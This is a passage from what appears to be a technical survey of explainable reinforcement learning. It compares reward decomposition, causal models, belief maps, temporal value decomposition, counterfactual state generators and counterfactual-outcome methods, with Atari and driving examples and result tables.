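The −10 also requires the designer to add a penalty for being caught, which the real game does not have. With the ordinary score, the decomposition would show 8 points from pills on the left and 3 on the right, and the explanation would be "more pills on the left", with no mention of the ghost.

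### The ancestor: proving that an action is best

The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation is older than deep reinforcement learning. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explained policies that a computer calculates from a complete model of the task. "Factored" means that named variables describe the state, such as the number of courses a student has completed. They write the value of a policy as a sum over situations:

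V = Σ (expected number of visits to the situation) × (reward there)

Visits are discounted, and the count can exceed 1 if a situation recurs. The method adds terms to the explanation one by one, in order of how much each contributes. It stops once the included terms are enough to show that the chosen action beats every other, even if each omitted situation brings its worst possible reward. A template then turns each term into a sentence. One resulting explanation is that two computer science courses are the best choice because they are likely to take the student to six completed courses by the final academic term "about 0.86 times", as often as any other choice would.

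The explanations were short. The course-advising model had 117.4 million states and 21 possible pairs of electives, but no explanation needed more than two terms. Explanations for a second model, which guides people with dementia through washing their hands, needed at most 6 of its 19 terms for any of the 382 starting states.

Juozapaitis and colleagues object that assuming the worst about every omitted term makes explanations longer than necessary. Their own version uses the disadvantages that the agent predicts and shows the user the important ones. A more important difference for learned policies is that an explanation in the sense of Khan and colleagues is a proof that the action is optimal, so none exists for a mistake. In Miller's terms, such a proof is a justification. It also serves as an explanation only because the computer chose the action by calculating which was best, and a trained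 network may not choose its actions that way.

Students who tried the course adviser kept asking why a choice was better than the one they preferred, so Khan and colleagues extended the system to show the same terms for both.

### Following a causal chain to the reward

Reward terms name the payoff but skip the steps that lead to it. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, supply those steps with an action influence model. This is a graph whose nodes are variables of the game and whose arrows are labelled with the actions through which one variable affects another. Their main example is a cut-down version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies, with four actions and nine variables. One chain runs:

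build a supply depot → more supply depots → more units of one's own → more enemy units and buildings destroyed → reward

A person draws the arrows between variables. For each variable and each action that affects it, a structural equation is then fitted by regression on the agent's training experience. The equation predicts the variable from those with arrows pointing to it. For example, the equation for the agent's own units under the action "train a unit" uses the numbers of supply depots and barracks.

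To answer "why build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the first variable that the action affects and the last ones before the reward, and leaves out the middle of a long chain. "Why not build barracks?" takes three steps:

1. Trace the chain for the depot, using the current values.
2. Trace the chain for the barracks, using the structural equations to work out the values under which building barracks would be the better choice.
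3. Report where the two differ.

In the worked example, the agent has one depot. If it had three, building barracks would be the better choice. The explanation is that the agent builds a depot to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action, assuming it takes the action with the largest forecast effect. With the best of three kinds of regression, the predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, between about 70% and 86% in four simpler tasks, and 57% in a walking task with continuous movements, which the method does not handle properly.

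Accurate predictions make the explanation more plausible, but the graph's arrows describe how the game works, not how the network chooses actions. If an agent had learned to build depots at fixed times regardless of what the enemy was doing, the graph would still explain each depot by the goal of destroying the enemy, because depots contribute to that goal in the game.

### Which future did the agent expect?

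A Q-value of 8 could represent eight nearby pellets or one larger, more distant prize, and Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which from the value alone. In their example, an agent has two opening moves that lead to different places. From either place, the best next move earns 2 points and ends the game. Both opening moves and the starting position are therefore worth 2, so nobody can tell from the starting position's value which route the agent will take. They conclude that general methods cannot recover the expected future from an agent trained in the usual way, and that researchers must record this information during training.

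The example does not quite support so broad a conclusion. Someone with all the Q-values and a copy of the game can play on from either move and watch where the agent goes, but what happens may differ from the future the Q-values were based on. For example, Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past hands. It overestimated the risk of going over 21 and stopped drawing cards too early. Playing its hands forward with a fair deck would show the true risk, not the overestimate that made it stop.

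Their solution is a belief map, H(s, a), which counts the discounted future visits to every combination of state and action. The agent updates it alongside the Q-value, where a* is the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ · Q(s′, a*)

H(s, a) moves towards [one visit to (s, a)] + γ · H(s′, a*)

The two rules differ only in what they add at each step, so if both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value exactly. For example, the map for going right at the junction might contain pellet squares worth 13 points in total and half an expected visit to a "caught" state with a reward of −20, which gives 13 − 10 = 3. The reward decomposition gives the same −10, but cannot show whether it comes from an even chance of losing 20 or a certain loss of 10.

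Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive explanation. In a task where a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger, subtracting the maps revealed two different routes that the agent valued equally and a position where the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck.

Belief maps work best on small problems. The tests used blackjack, a taxi task with 500 states, and a pole-balancing task divided into 162 states. An Atari game has too many possible screens to list. With neural networks, belief maps also no longer match the Q-values exactly, because the networks start from random weights. Yau and colleagues suggest counting human concepts instead of states, so that one could explain a chess move by saying that it will lead to a pinned knight.

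They call these expected futures "intended outcomes", but a belief map also includes side effects and doesn't distinguish the two. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test that does. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action at least as good. Suppose an agent goes left at the junction, expecting to escape the ghost and leave the power pill uneaten. If going right also guaranteed escape, it would be worth 13, compared with 8 for going left, so the agent intended to escape. Guaranteeing that the pill stays uneaten would not improve going right, so the uneaten pill was a side effect.

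### Influences from the agent's training experience

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent's own learning alone and train additional networks beside it. Each of these influence predictors learns about one source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase, from the agent's experience:

U_c(s, a) moves towards |r_c| + γ · (largest U_c in the next state)

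The vertical bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so U measures how strongly a source affects a situation, whether for good or bad. When a user asks why the agent did not go up, a simulator runs both the agent's route and the user's. The method compares the average influences along the two routes and fills in a sentence, such as one saying that going up passes through regions influenced by dangerous obstacles.

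Because the formula takes the largest U in the next state, it treats the agent as heading for the stairs, even though they are a danger. The staircase predictor therefore measures how easily the agent could reach the stairs, not how likely it is to fall. Similarly, the ghost's influence on the right corridor at the junction would be high even if the agent's policy could reliably get past the ghost.

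Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether the predictors, combined, pick the same action as the agent. In a simple grid world, they agreed with the agent 72% of the time when the researchers subtracted the negative influence from the positive, and 76% when a trained classifier combined the two. The predictors were more reliable where at least one influence was strong, with agreement using subtraction rising to 83%, and above 90% with a higher threshold for a strong influence. But agreement does not show that the predictors capture why the agent acted, since two systems can choose the same action for different reasons.

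### Spreading the value out over time

More recent work divides the value by when the reward arrives. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone with two routes, worth 3.26 and 3.52. The figures look similar, but the first route leads to one treasure at the end and the second to a series of coins:

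- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The undiscounted rewards are equal at 4 points each, so the drone prefers down only because the coins arrive sooner.

Towers and colleagues obtain such lists by giving the network one output for each of the next N rewards and one more for all later rewards. The outputs for an action add up to its Q-value. The network learns each output from the next state's list, shifted by one place, because a reward that is five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move. For long games, one output can cover several steps, so six outputs of five steps each would cover the next 30 steps.

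Towers and colleagues applied this method to Atari games. They used trained agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man as teachers for new agents with the longer output, and the new agents' scores came close to their teachers'. One can also draw a saliency map for a single future reward to show which part of the screen that forecast depends on. This partly solves the problem of labels that identify a reward but not its cue.

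Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, train separate predictors for a policy that already exists. For each action and each future step h, a predictor estimates the average outcome O_h. The user chooses the outcome, which can be one kind of reward or an event, such as being caught by a ghost. For an event, the estimate is simply its probability at that step. When the outcome is the reward, the estimates add up to the Q-value:

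Q(s, a) = O₀ + γ·O₁ + γ²·O₂ + …

In practice the list must stop after some number of steps, H. With outcomes between −1 and 1, the part left out can be as large as γᴴ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, that is about 37 out of a possible 100. Stopping after 500 steps brings this limit below 1, but requires 500 estimates for every outcome.

The method of Ruggeri and colleagues requires no model of the environment and no change to the agent. But its predictors describe what is likely to happen under the policy, which may differ from the forecast inside the agent's own value estimate. For the blackjack agent trained on too few hands, predictors trained on plentiful data would give the true risk of going bust, but not the reason the agent stopped early. The longer output of Towers and colleagues does contain the forecast that the agent acts on, but this is a new agent, which may have different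 reasons from its teacher even if it scores similarly.

### What the explanations cost

Most of these methods need something that a standard Atari agent does not come with:

| Method | What people must supply | What must be trained for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A full model of the task | Nothing |
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | Named kinds of reward | An agent with one value per kind |
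| Madumal and colleagues | A causal graph | Structural equations |
| Yau and colleagues | A manageable set of states | A belief map, alongside the agent |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Named sources of reward and a simulator | One predictor per source |
| Towers and colleagues | Nothing beyond the usual reward | An agent with a longer output |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | Outcomes of interest | Predictors for each outcome and step |

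Defenders of reward decomposition reply that the reward is often already split. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite an agent for the game Dota 2 whose reward was the sum of more than ten named quantities, such as kills and deaths. Training normally uses only the sum, so keeping the quantities separate takes the designer little extra work. This reply is weaker for Atari games, which provide only a score.

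The agent can also learn how to split the reward. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) propose a new way to do this in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, noting that earlier methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or made the agent perform worse. But the learned parts have no names, so someone would have to work out whether a part stood for ghosts or pills before using it in an explanation.

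Madumal and colleagues defend the hand-made graph by arguing that stating which variables affect which is much easier than modelling a whole game, and that the arrows can be tested against data. They also found that linear regression was adequate for the extra training in most of their tasks and took a fraction of a second. Their defence is convincing for nine named variables, but an agent that works from pixels would first need a reliable way to extract such variables from the screen.

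These replies don't help much with agents that output action probabilities directly. Many such agents also learn a value estimate, but they use it to guide training, while a separate part of the network picks the action. Splitting the estimate shows only which rewards the agent's critic predicts. The components of a value estimate are part of the decision only when the agent chooses by comparing Q-values.

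## Explaining by the smallest change of scene that changes the action

A counterfactual state for the junction is a picture of almost the same scene, changed just enough that Ms. Pac-Man goes right instead of left. The definition depends only on which action the policy chooses on each screen, so it applies both to agents that compare Q-values and to agents that output action probabilities.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced explanations of this kind to machine learning in 2017, for decisions such as credit scoring. A rejected applicant might learn that they would have received the loan if their income had been slightly higher. The smallest useful change is much harder to find for an Atari agent, because its input is a stack of pictures rather than a few entries on a form.

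### The case for showing another scene

A saliency map can mark the ghost as important, but it doesn't show whether the agent's choice depended on the ghost's position, colour or presence. A counterfactual state shows a change that would alter the action, such as turning the ghost blue or moving it down the corridor. Olson and colleagues generated one for Q*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid and recolours its squares. In the altered frame, the square up and to the right already has its new colour, and the agent hops up and to the left.

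People often explain behaviour this way too. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, imagine a warehouse robot that takes a detour. A person would probably explain that the robot would have gone straight to its target if no worker had been in the way. Their Atari example is a Pac-Man agent that does not take the shortest path to a pill. A nearby ghost may be the reason, or the agent may not recognise that the path is the shortest. The agent takes the shortest path in a counterfactual frame without the ghost, which suggests that the ghost was the reason.

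Anyone who has the agent can check such an explanation by running the policy on the altered picture. If the agent still goes left, the explanation is wrong. Saliency maps and causal chains cannot be tested as directly. An investigator can also undo the changes one at a time to find out which are needed to produce the new action.

Passing the test shows that the policy chooses the new action on the new picture. A smaller change might also have produced that action, and the policy may be responding to some part of the change that no person would notice.

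Olson and colleagues designed their first version in 2019 for acceptance testing by users who need no knowledge of machine learning. The altered frames help these users judge whether the agent's choices depend on the relevant parts of the screen.

### What counts as the smallest change

Given a state s, a policy π and another action a′, the problem is:

find the s′ with the smallest distance d(s, s′) such that π(s′) = a′

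The answer depends heavily on how one measures distance. At the junction, where Q(left) is 8 and Q(right) is 3, removing the ghost raises Q(right) only to 7, which is not enough to change the action. Suppose that each pellet removed from the left corridor lowers Q(left) by 1. Two changes of scene would then work:

- Remove the ghost and two pellets, which gives 6 for left and 7 for right.
- Leave the ghost and remove six pellets, which gives 2 for left and 3 for right.

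The change that removes the ghost alters three objects, the ghost and two pellets, so it is smaller by object count than the change that removes six pellets. But if a ghost covers 60 pixels and a pellet 8, the first change alters 76 pixels and the second only 48. Counting objects therefore produces an explanation about the ghost, while counting pixels produces one about pellets, although the agent is the same.

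Searching directly over pixels tends to fail in another way, because the nearest image that changes the action often looks identical to the original or like noise. Olson and colleagues tried the Contrastive Explanations Method, which was developed for classifiers. Even after they searched extensively over its settings, it returned either the original Atari frame or a frame full of "snow".

They also tried retrieving real frames from 25 million stored moments of play. Among the moments when the agent had taken the desired action, they chose the one most similar to the current frame in the agent's internal representation. The retrieved frames were realistic, but many were very different from the original. Some had an extra alien on the opposite side of the screen, and in others the game had restarted. They needed a network that generates new frames to get one that was both realistic and close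 to the original.

### A generator that redraws the frame

Olson and colleagues' 2021 method splits a trained agent's network in two. The first part, A, turns the input into a list of 256 numbers, z. The second part, the last layer, turns z into a probability for each action. They let the agent play for 25 million steps, with some random moves for variety, and trained four more components on the recorded play.

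**The encoder** compresses each frame into just 16 numbers, E(s).

**The generator** redraws the frame from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Its training penalises the squared difference between the redrawn frame and the real one. The plan is to change the probabilities later and see how the picture changes. This training alone isn't enough, because the 16 numbers already hold enough information to redraw the frame, so the generator learns to ignore the probabilities.

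The discriminator solves this problem by acting as the encoder's adversary. It learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. The encoder therefore drops information that would reveal the action, and the generator has to get it from the action probabilities.

**The Wasserstein autoencoder** provides a space to search in. It learns to translate the agent's 256 numbers, z, into a more compact list of 128 numbers, z_w, in which similar situations lie close together, and to translate them back. Setting the probability of "right" to 100% by hand could produce a bad picture, because the generator would receive probabilities that the agent hardly ever produces. Searching z directly has a similar drawback, since many points between real examples correspond to no real situation. When Olson and colleagues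 ran the agent on numbers that had been translated and restored, its average score stayed the same, so the translation preserves what the agent needs to play.

To produce a counterfactual state, the method searches for the z_w that minimises:

‖z_w − E_W(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_W(z_w), a′))

E_W and D_W are the two halves of the autoencoder. The first term is the squared distance from the original situation, which keeps the search close to its start. The second term falls as the new action becomes more likely, from about −0.7 at a probability of 50% to −2.3 at 90% and −4.6 at 99%. When the search ends, the generator uses the resulting action probabilities and the original 16 numbers to draw s′.

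A bullet in Space Invaders covers so few pixels that a generator can leave it out with almost no increase in total error, while it makes tiny improvements to thousands of background pixels. To counter this, Olson and colleagues used loss clipping, which stops rewarding improvements to any pixel already within 2 brightness levels (out of 255) of the correct value. Larger errors, such as a missing bullet, then count for more. Bullets still disappeared occasionally, and they warn that this could matter in a game like Pong, where the ball is just as small.

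### How much of the picture comes from the agent?

The search moves through 128 dimensions, but the generator receives only the resulting action probabilities from it. For Space Invaders, these are six numbers, which don't specify which alien to remove. The generator fills in the details from frames that went with similar probabilities in training, so s′ is more like a typical scene for those probabilities than a record of what the search found. Olson and colleagues also tried passing the 128 numbers to the generator, but found no difference in quality and kept the simpler design.

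The discriminator also penalises any information that predicts the action, whether or not the agent uses it. Suppose the ghosts are usually blue when an agent heads right, but the agent ignores ghosts and responds only to pellets. The encoder would still learn to drop the ghosts' colour, and the generator might make them blue in the counterfactual frame. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the agent was waiting for the ghosts to turn blue.

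The size of the visible change depends partly on a setting the researchers choose, λ, which controls how strongly training removes action information from the 16 numbers. Low values produce almost imperceptible changes, and high values produce distorted frames. Olson and colleagues used 50 for most agents and 100 for one, to make its changes easier to see. They report that a fairly wide range of values works well, but a change is "minimal" only for a given λ.

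Their case for including every component is also weaker than they suggest. They removed or rearranged parts of the system in ten experiments and concluded that each part is necessary for high-quality pictures. But in one experiment, they dropped the autoencoder and raised the new action's probability by hand until it was just above the original action's. They report that these pictures were as good as those of the full method, with a small but meaningful change. Their remaining reason for the autoencoder is that the agent might not produce the hand-edited probabilities itself.

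### Good and bad frames

Many of the generated frames make sense to someone who knows the game. In Space Invaders, removing one enemy changed the action from moving left and shooting to moving right. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies, the generator added an enemy on the left to make the agent turn the submarine around while firing. In Crazy Climber, where the player scales a building, the agent climbed when an enemy above it was removed.

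An object that never changes can be informative too. Olson and colleagues trained one Space Invaders agent with its own ship hidden from its input, and the ship stayed where it was in all the counterfactual frames for this agent.

In a worse Seaquest frame, the generator drew two submarines, one at each candidate position, although the game has only one and no training frame contained two. This is a natural failure for a network trained on squared error. If the 16 numbers indicate one position and the altered probabilities indicate another, drawing both submarines can produce a smaller error than drawing only the wrong one. Such a frame doesn't show a person where the submarine would have to be for the agent to act differently.

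For many target actions the generated picture did not change at all, so when Olson and colleagues chose examples to show people, they picked the action that required the largest change in the 128 numbers. The published pictures are not hand-picked, but this rule favours cases in which the picture visibly changes.

They chose not to score their frames by the probability that the agent takes the intended action, because this number can be high for obviously fake frames and for changes too small to see. That is a good reason not to rely on it alone. But the measurement is still needed, because a frame is not a counterfactual state unless the agent takes the intended action, however good the frame looks.

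### Treating actions as kinds of picture

Huber and colleagues made that measurement and also proposed a simpler generator. They treat the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background unchanged. They group frames by the action the agent takes, such as going left or going right, and the generator learns to translate frames from one group to another.

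They used StarGAN, an existing system that translates images among several categories with a single generator. The generator receives a frame and a target action and draws a new frame. A discriminator learns both to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict which action the agent takes on a frame. The generator's training combines three penalties:

- The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator can tell that the frame is generated.
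- The classification loss is high when the discriminator predicts an action other than the target.
- The reconstruction loss is high when translating the frame to the target action and back again does not restore the original.

The reconstruction loss discourages unnecessary changes, because anything the generator erases when it alters the scene is hard to restore when it converts the scene back. Huber and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the classification loss.

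This method requires only frames labelled with the agent's choices and no access to the agent's internals, so it works with any learning algorithm. However, the generator is trained using the discriminator's imitation of the agent rather than the agent itself. Where the imitation is wrong, the real agent may not choose the intended action when given the generated frame.

Huber and colleagues also took more care over the training data. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, agents repeat the same routes in game after game, and some actions are much more common than others. To correct for this, they:

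1. let the agent play with 20% random moves, to reach more varied situations;
2. discarded the frames on which the move was random, since the label would not be the agent's own choice;
3. removed duplicates;
4. dropped frames from the common actions until every action had the same number;
5. set some frames aside for testing.

They collected 400,000 frames for each agent. For an agent that earned a point for every step it survived, only about 40,600 frames remained after cleaning. They cleaned the Space Invaders data less thoroughly, to stay closer to the earlier experiments.

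### How often the new frame changes the action

Three measures have become common for judging counterfactual states. Validity is the share of generated frames on which the agent really takes the intended action:

validity = (frames that produce the intended action) / (all generated frames)

Proximity and sparsity measure how close the new frame is to the old one. If S is the number of colour values in a frame (three for each pixel), then:

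proximity = 1 − (sum of all changes in colour values) / (255 · S)

sparsity = 1 − (number of colour values that changed) / S

Proximity and sparsity both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, but they can rank the same two changes differently. Changing 1% of the values by half the possible range gives a proximity of 0.995 and a sparsity of 0.99. Brightening the whole screen by one level gives a slightly better proximity, 0.996, but a sparsity of 0. A generator that returned the original frame would score 1 on both, so neither score means much without validity.

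Huber and colleagues tested three Ms. Pac-Man agents, each trained with a different reward, and the two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained:

| Agent | Validity, Huber and colleagues | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Sparsity, Huber and colleagues | Sparsity, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary score | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, power pills only | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
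| Ms. Pac-Man, survival only | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, own ship hidden | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The earlier method does badly here. Most of its scores are close to what a generator that ignored the target would get if the targets were spread evenly. That would be about 20% for the Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had five actions, and 17% for the Space Invaders agents, which had six. Huber and colleagues suggest that the earlier generator fails because nothing in its training requires the finished pixels to produce the intended action. They add that it is good at leaving irrelevant objects alone, though, which may explain why its frames helped people spot the agent with the hidden ship.

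The newer method is clearly better, but on the survival agent more than half of its frames still fail to produce the intended action. Part of its advantage comes from cleaning the data. Without cleaning, validity for the agent trained on the ordinary score fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and sparsity fell to 0.50. That is still well above the earlier method's 0.28. The newer generator takes about a hundredth of a second per frame because it needs only a single pass through the network and no search.

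For Ms. Pac-Man, a sparsity of 0.73 means that 27% of the colour values changed. Proximity was 0.997, so those values changed by an average of about 3 levels out of 255, and most of the altered screen looks the same to a person. If a frame shows a missing ghost and thousands of faint differences, a viewer will attribute the agent's new action to the missing ghost, but validity doesn't show which of the changes caused it. One could test this by removing only the ghost from the original frame and running the policy again.

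### The test leaves out motion

Both methods generate a single frame, but the agents take four as input. To run the agent on a counterfactual frame, Huber and colleagues give it a stack of four copies of that frame. They reason that the latest frame generally influences the decision most.

In such a stack nothing moves, so an approaching ghost looks the same as one moving away. A generator limited to one frame can't produce the counterfactual state "the same ghost, moving away", which might be the smallest change that makes the agent go right.

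The copying also makes the validity figures harder to interpret. The agent may respond oddly to a frozen game, which could make a good frame fail or a bad one pass. One control would be to copy the original frame four times and run the agent on that stack. If the agent switches to the new action there too, the switch can't be attributed to the generator's changes.

### Searching over objects instead of pixels

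Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, raise the same difficulty. An agent that takes in four frames needs four counterfactual frames, and the movement between them has to make sense. Their solution is to change the positions of objects and draw the frames afterwards:

1. Train an agent, the teacher, on images in the usual way.
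2. Train a small student network to give the same outputs from a list of object positions. For Pong the list has 16 numbers, based on the positions of the ball and paddles.
3. Search for the smallest change to the list that makes the student choose the new action.
4. Draw the altered list as images and run the teacher on them. The result counts as valid only if the teacher changes its action and agrees with the student.

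The search minimises a formula that goes back to Wachter and colleagues:

λ · (student's output − desired output)² + distance between the old list and the new one

Here λ sets the balance between changing the action and staying close to the original scene. Samadi and colleagues found that, for one agent in a highway-driving simulation, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced the share of altered pixels from 1.9% to 0.4%, but validity fell from 97% to 22%.

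They also compared their method with the two earlier generators. For Pong, the table gives the validity, with the share of pixels changed in brackets:

| Agent's learning algorithm | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues | Samadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 96% (93%) | 68% (80%) | 76% (0.15%) |
| DQN | 92% (96%) | 66% (57%) | 89% (0.11%) |
| PPO | 71% (92%) | 85% (82%) | 92% (0.14%) |

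In an 84-by-84 frame, 0.14% is about ten pixels, or roughly one small object. The other two methods redraw most of the screen, and in the examples shown they sometimes add a second ball or paddle. In a roundabout-driving task, the method of Olson and colleagues produced no usable results.

The method of Olson and colleagues reaches a validity of 71–96% here, against 17–28% in the tests by Huber and colleagues. The games differ, and the Pong agents choose among only three actions. A generator that alters more than 90% of the pixels can also more easily change the agent's choice. Validity figures from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a high figure means little when almost the whole frame has changed. Sparsity is even easier to misread, because Samadi and colleagues use the word for the share of pixels that changed, so lower is better.

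Samadi and colleagues' method draws the scene from a list, which ensures that every car looks like a car and that Pong has only one ball. But the formula doesn't stop the search from putting two cars in the same place, or the ball where it could not have travelled, so their claim that the method guarantees plausible scenes is too strong. The method finds the smallest change that alters the student's action, but a smaller one might alter the teacher's. How well the student imitates the teacher varies a lot with the training formula. The DQN teacher averaged 19.3 points at Pong, and its students averaged between 5.6 and 21.

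Their earlier saliency-guided generator for driving systems, SAFE, belongs to the family of image generators that they now criticise for implausible scenes.

When counterfactual states take little computation to generate, many of them together can trace the boundary between two actions. Samadi and colleagues used this to compare three driving agents by the time left before a collision with the car ahead. All three chose to speed up in the same scene, but the DQN agent kept a larger safety margin, while the A2C agent changed lanes only when a collision was very close. The researchers also fitted a decision tree to a set of counterfactual states and extracted simple rules. Roughly stated, one rule is that the PPO agent moves left when a collision is less than 4.23 seconds away in front, less than 3.5 seconds away on the right and less than 10.48 seconds away on the left. The last condition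 is odd because it allows the agent to move left even when a car there is close, which shows how much such rules simplify the agent's behaviour.

### Exact answers in small worlds

When named variables describe a state and each takes only a few values, a search can find the nearest counterfactual states without a generator. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) checks every nearby state in order of distance. The distance is the sum of the differences in numerical variables, such as coordinates, plus 1 for each categorical variable that differs, such as a passenger's location.

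The search starts from the original state and runs the actual policy on every state one step away, then two steps away, and so on. It expands only from states in which the action stays the same. These states form what Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region, the connected set of similar states in which the agent takes the same action. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. Because the search finishes each distance before starting the next, it cannot miss a closer counterfactual.

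They tested this on a taxi task in which the agent drives around a 5-by-5 grid, picks up a passenger and delivers her to one of four landmarks. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, the trained agent chose to pick her up. The robustness region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should, because a pickup works only when the two are in the same place.

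In one state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. The fully trained agent's region for that state contained 125 states. The half-trained agent wrongly drove north, and its region contained only one state, so any one-step change would have altered its action. A small region is therefore a good sign for a pickup but a bad sign for ordinary driving, and someone who doesn't know the task cannot tell from the size alone whether the agent is precise or unreliable.

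Exactness also depends on choices a person makes beforehand. In the taxi task, moving the passenger to the far corner of the grid counts as one step, the same as moving the taxi one square, because landmarks have no order. A different description of the state could give a different "smallest" change. The search also deliberately includes states that could never be reached from the original one in play.

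The method's guarantee covers the nearest state where the agent takes any other action, but not the nearest state where it takes a specific alternative (a named foil). Suppose a user asks "why not right?" and the nearest state where the agent goes right lies beyond a region where it stops. The search will halt at the boundary with "stop" and may never reach the state where the agent goes right, so it answers "why not something else?" instead.

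For Atari, an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as the distance grows. If we treat the console's 128 bytes of memory as numerical variables, a state could have up to 256 neighbours at distance one, about 33,000 at distance two and 2.8 million at distance three. Moving a ghost ten pixels could easily require a distance of ten. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops at the first distance where the action changes, but it only helps if that distance is small.

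### A fast generator against a slow search

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, August 2026) shows what is lost by generating counterfactual states instead of searching for them. Gajcin and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, where the agent moves bikes between stations to prevent shortages and 38 numbers describe each state. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with numbers instead of images and compared it with three versions of RACCER, which searches for counterfactual states by simulating other sequences of actions, so every state it finds can actually arise.

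| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| States with an explanation | 99% | 99% |
| Training beforehand | About 14 hours | None |
| Time per explanation | Under a thousandth of a second | 35 to 191 seconds |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% to 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% |

A state counts as plausible here if it passes three checks, one of which is that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. RACCER's states always pass because they come from the simulator. The generator's 82% probably overstates how many of its states are possible, since a state could pass all three checks and still be impossible for another reason. Gajcin and colleagues recommend filtering the generator's output, which adds little time because each attempt is so quick, but it requires that somebody can write down the rules.

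In the bike-sharing test, any change of action counted as valid, so the 99% validity there does not show that the generator works far better than it did on Atari, where validity was 46–70%. An action consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so sending nine bikes instead of ten counted as a change. Few people would ask why the agent sent ten bikes rather than nine, and an explanation that changed more than two-thirds of the state to answer that question would tell them little.

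## Explaining by what would have followed from another action

A counterfactual state shows a scene in which Ms. Pac-Man would have gone right, but not what would have happened if she had gone right in the actual scene.

The value of a sequential agent's move appears only over time, but a counterfactual state explains one reaction and leaves out everything that follows. Two agents could therefore have the same counterfactual states at the junction, even if one goes on to clear the left corridor and the other runs into a second ghost there. Gajcin and Dusparic add that a single action is often too small to be worth explaining. The passenger of a self-driving car is unlikely to ask why it changed its steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it took this route. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, and few of them would interest anyone on their own.

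The agent's Q-value for the other move is a poor substitute for running the game forward from that move. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) put agents trained on the Atari game Amidar into situations outside their usual play and found that they consistently overestimated the value of these situations. A move that an agent normally avoids can lead to such a situation, so its Q-value may be too high.

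### Forcing the second-best move

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, introduce COViz, a method that shows two futures side by side. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. At each state s of an episode, COViz goes through four steps:

1. Look up the agent's preferred action and its second-best action.
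2. Force the second-best action, let the agent follow its own policy from there, and record the seven states that come after s.
3. Return the simulator to s.
4. Take the preferred action and carry on with the episode.

Amitai and colleagues tried this in a highway-driving simulation. The viewer sees the agent's green car and a red rectangle that starts around the car and then follows the alternative course.

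The method uses the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, though it would also accept the worst action or one that the user names. The choice matters when there are more than two actions. If the second-best action at the junction is to stand still, a user who wanted to know about going right learns nothing about it.

Two hundred simulated drives give far more pairs of futures than anyone could watch. To pick a few, COViz scores each state by how differently its two branches end:

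importance of s = | V(last state of the chosen branch) − V(last state of the alternative branch) |

V is the agent's own estimate of how much a position is worth. If going left leads to a position worth 7 and going right leads to a position worth 2, the junction scores 5. The score doesn't count anything the agent collects along the way. If the agent picked up five extra pellets on the right branch and both branches ended in equally good positions, the junction would score 0.

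Amitai and colleagues also tried selecting the moments with the largest differences in Q-value, as HIGHLIGHTS does. This failed because the agent usually returned to its original path straight after the forced action, making the two videos almost identical. The agent has a stronger incentive to undo an action when that action is much worse than its original choice. For example, Ms. Pac-Man would take one step to the right, then turn round and follow the left corridor. Amitai and colleagues note that this depends on the task, since some moves can't be undone, and suggest forcing a whole sequence of alternative actions instead. A longer forced sequence makes the difference clearer, but less of what follows is the agent's own behaviour. The method would also need a much longer horizon for Atari games, where seven decisions cover less than half a second.

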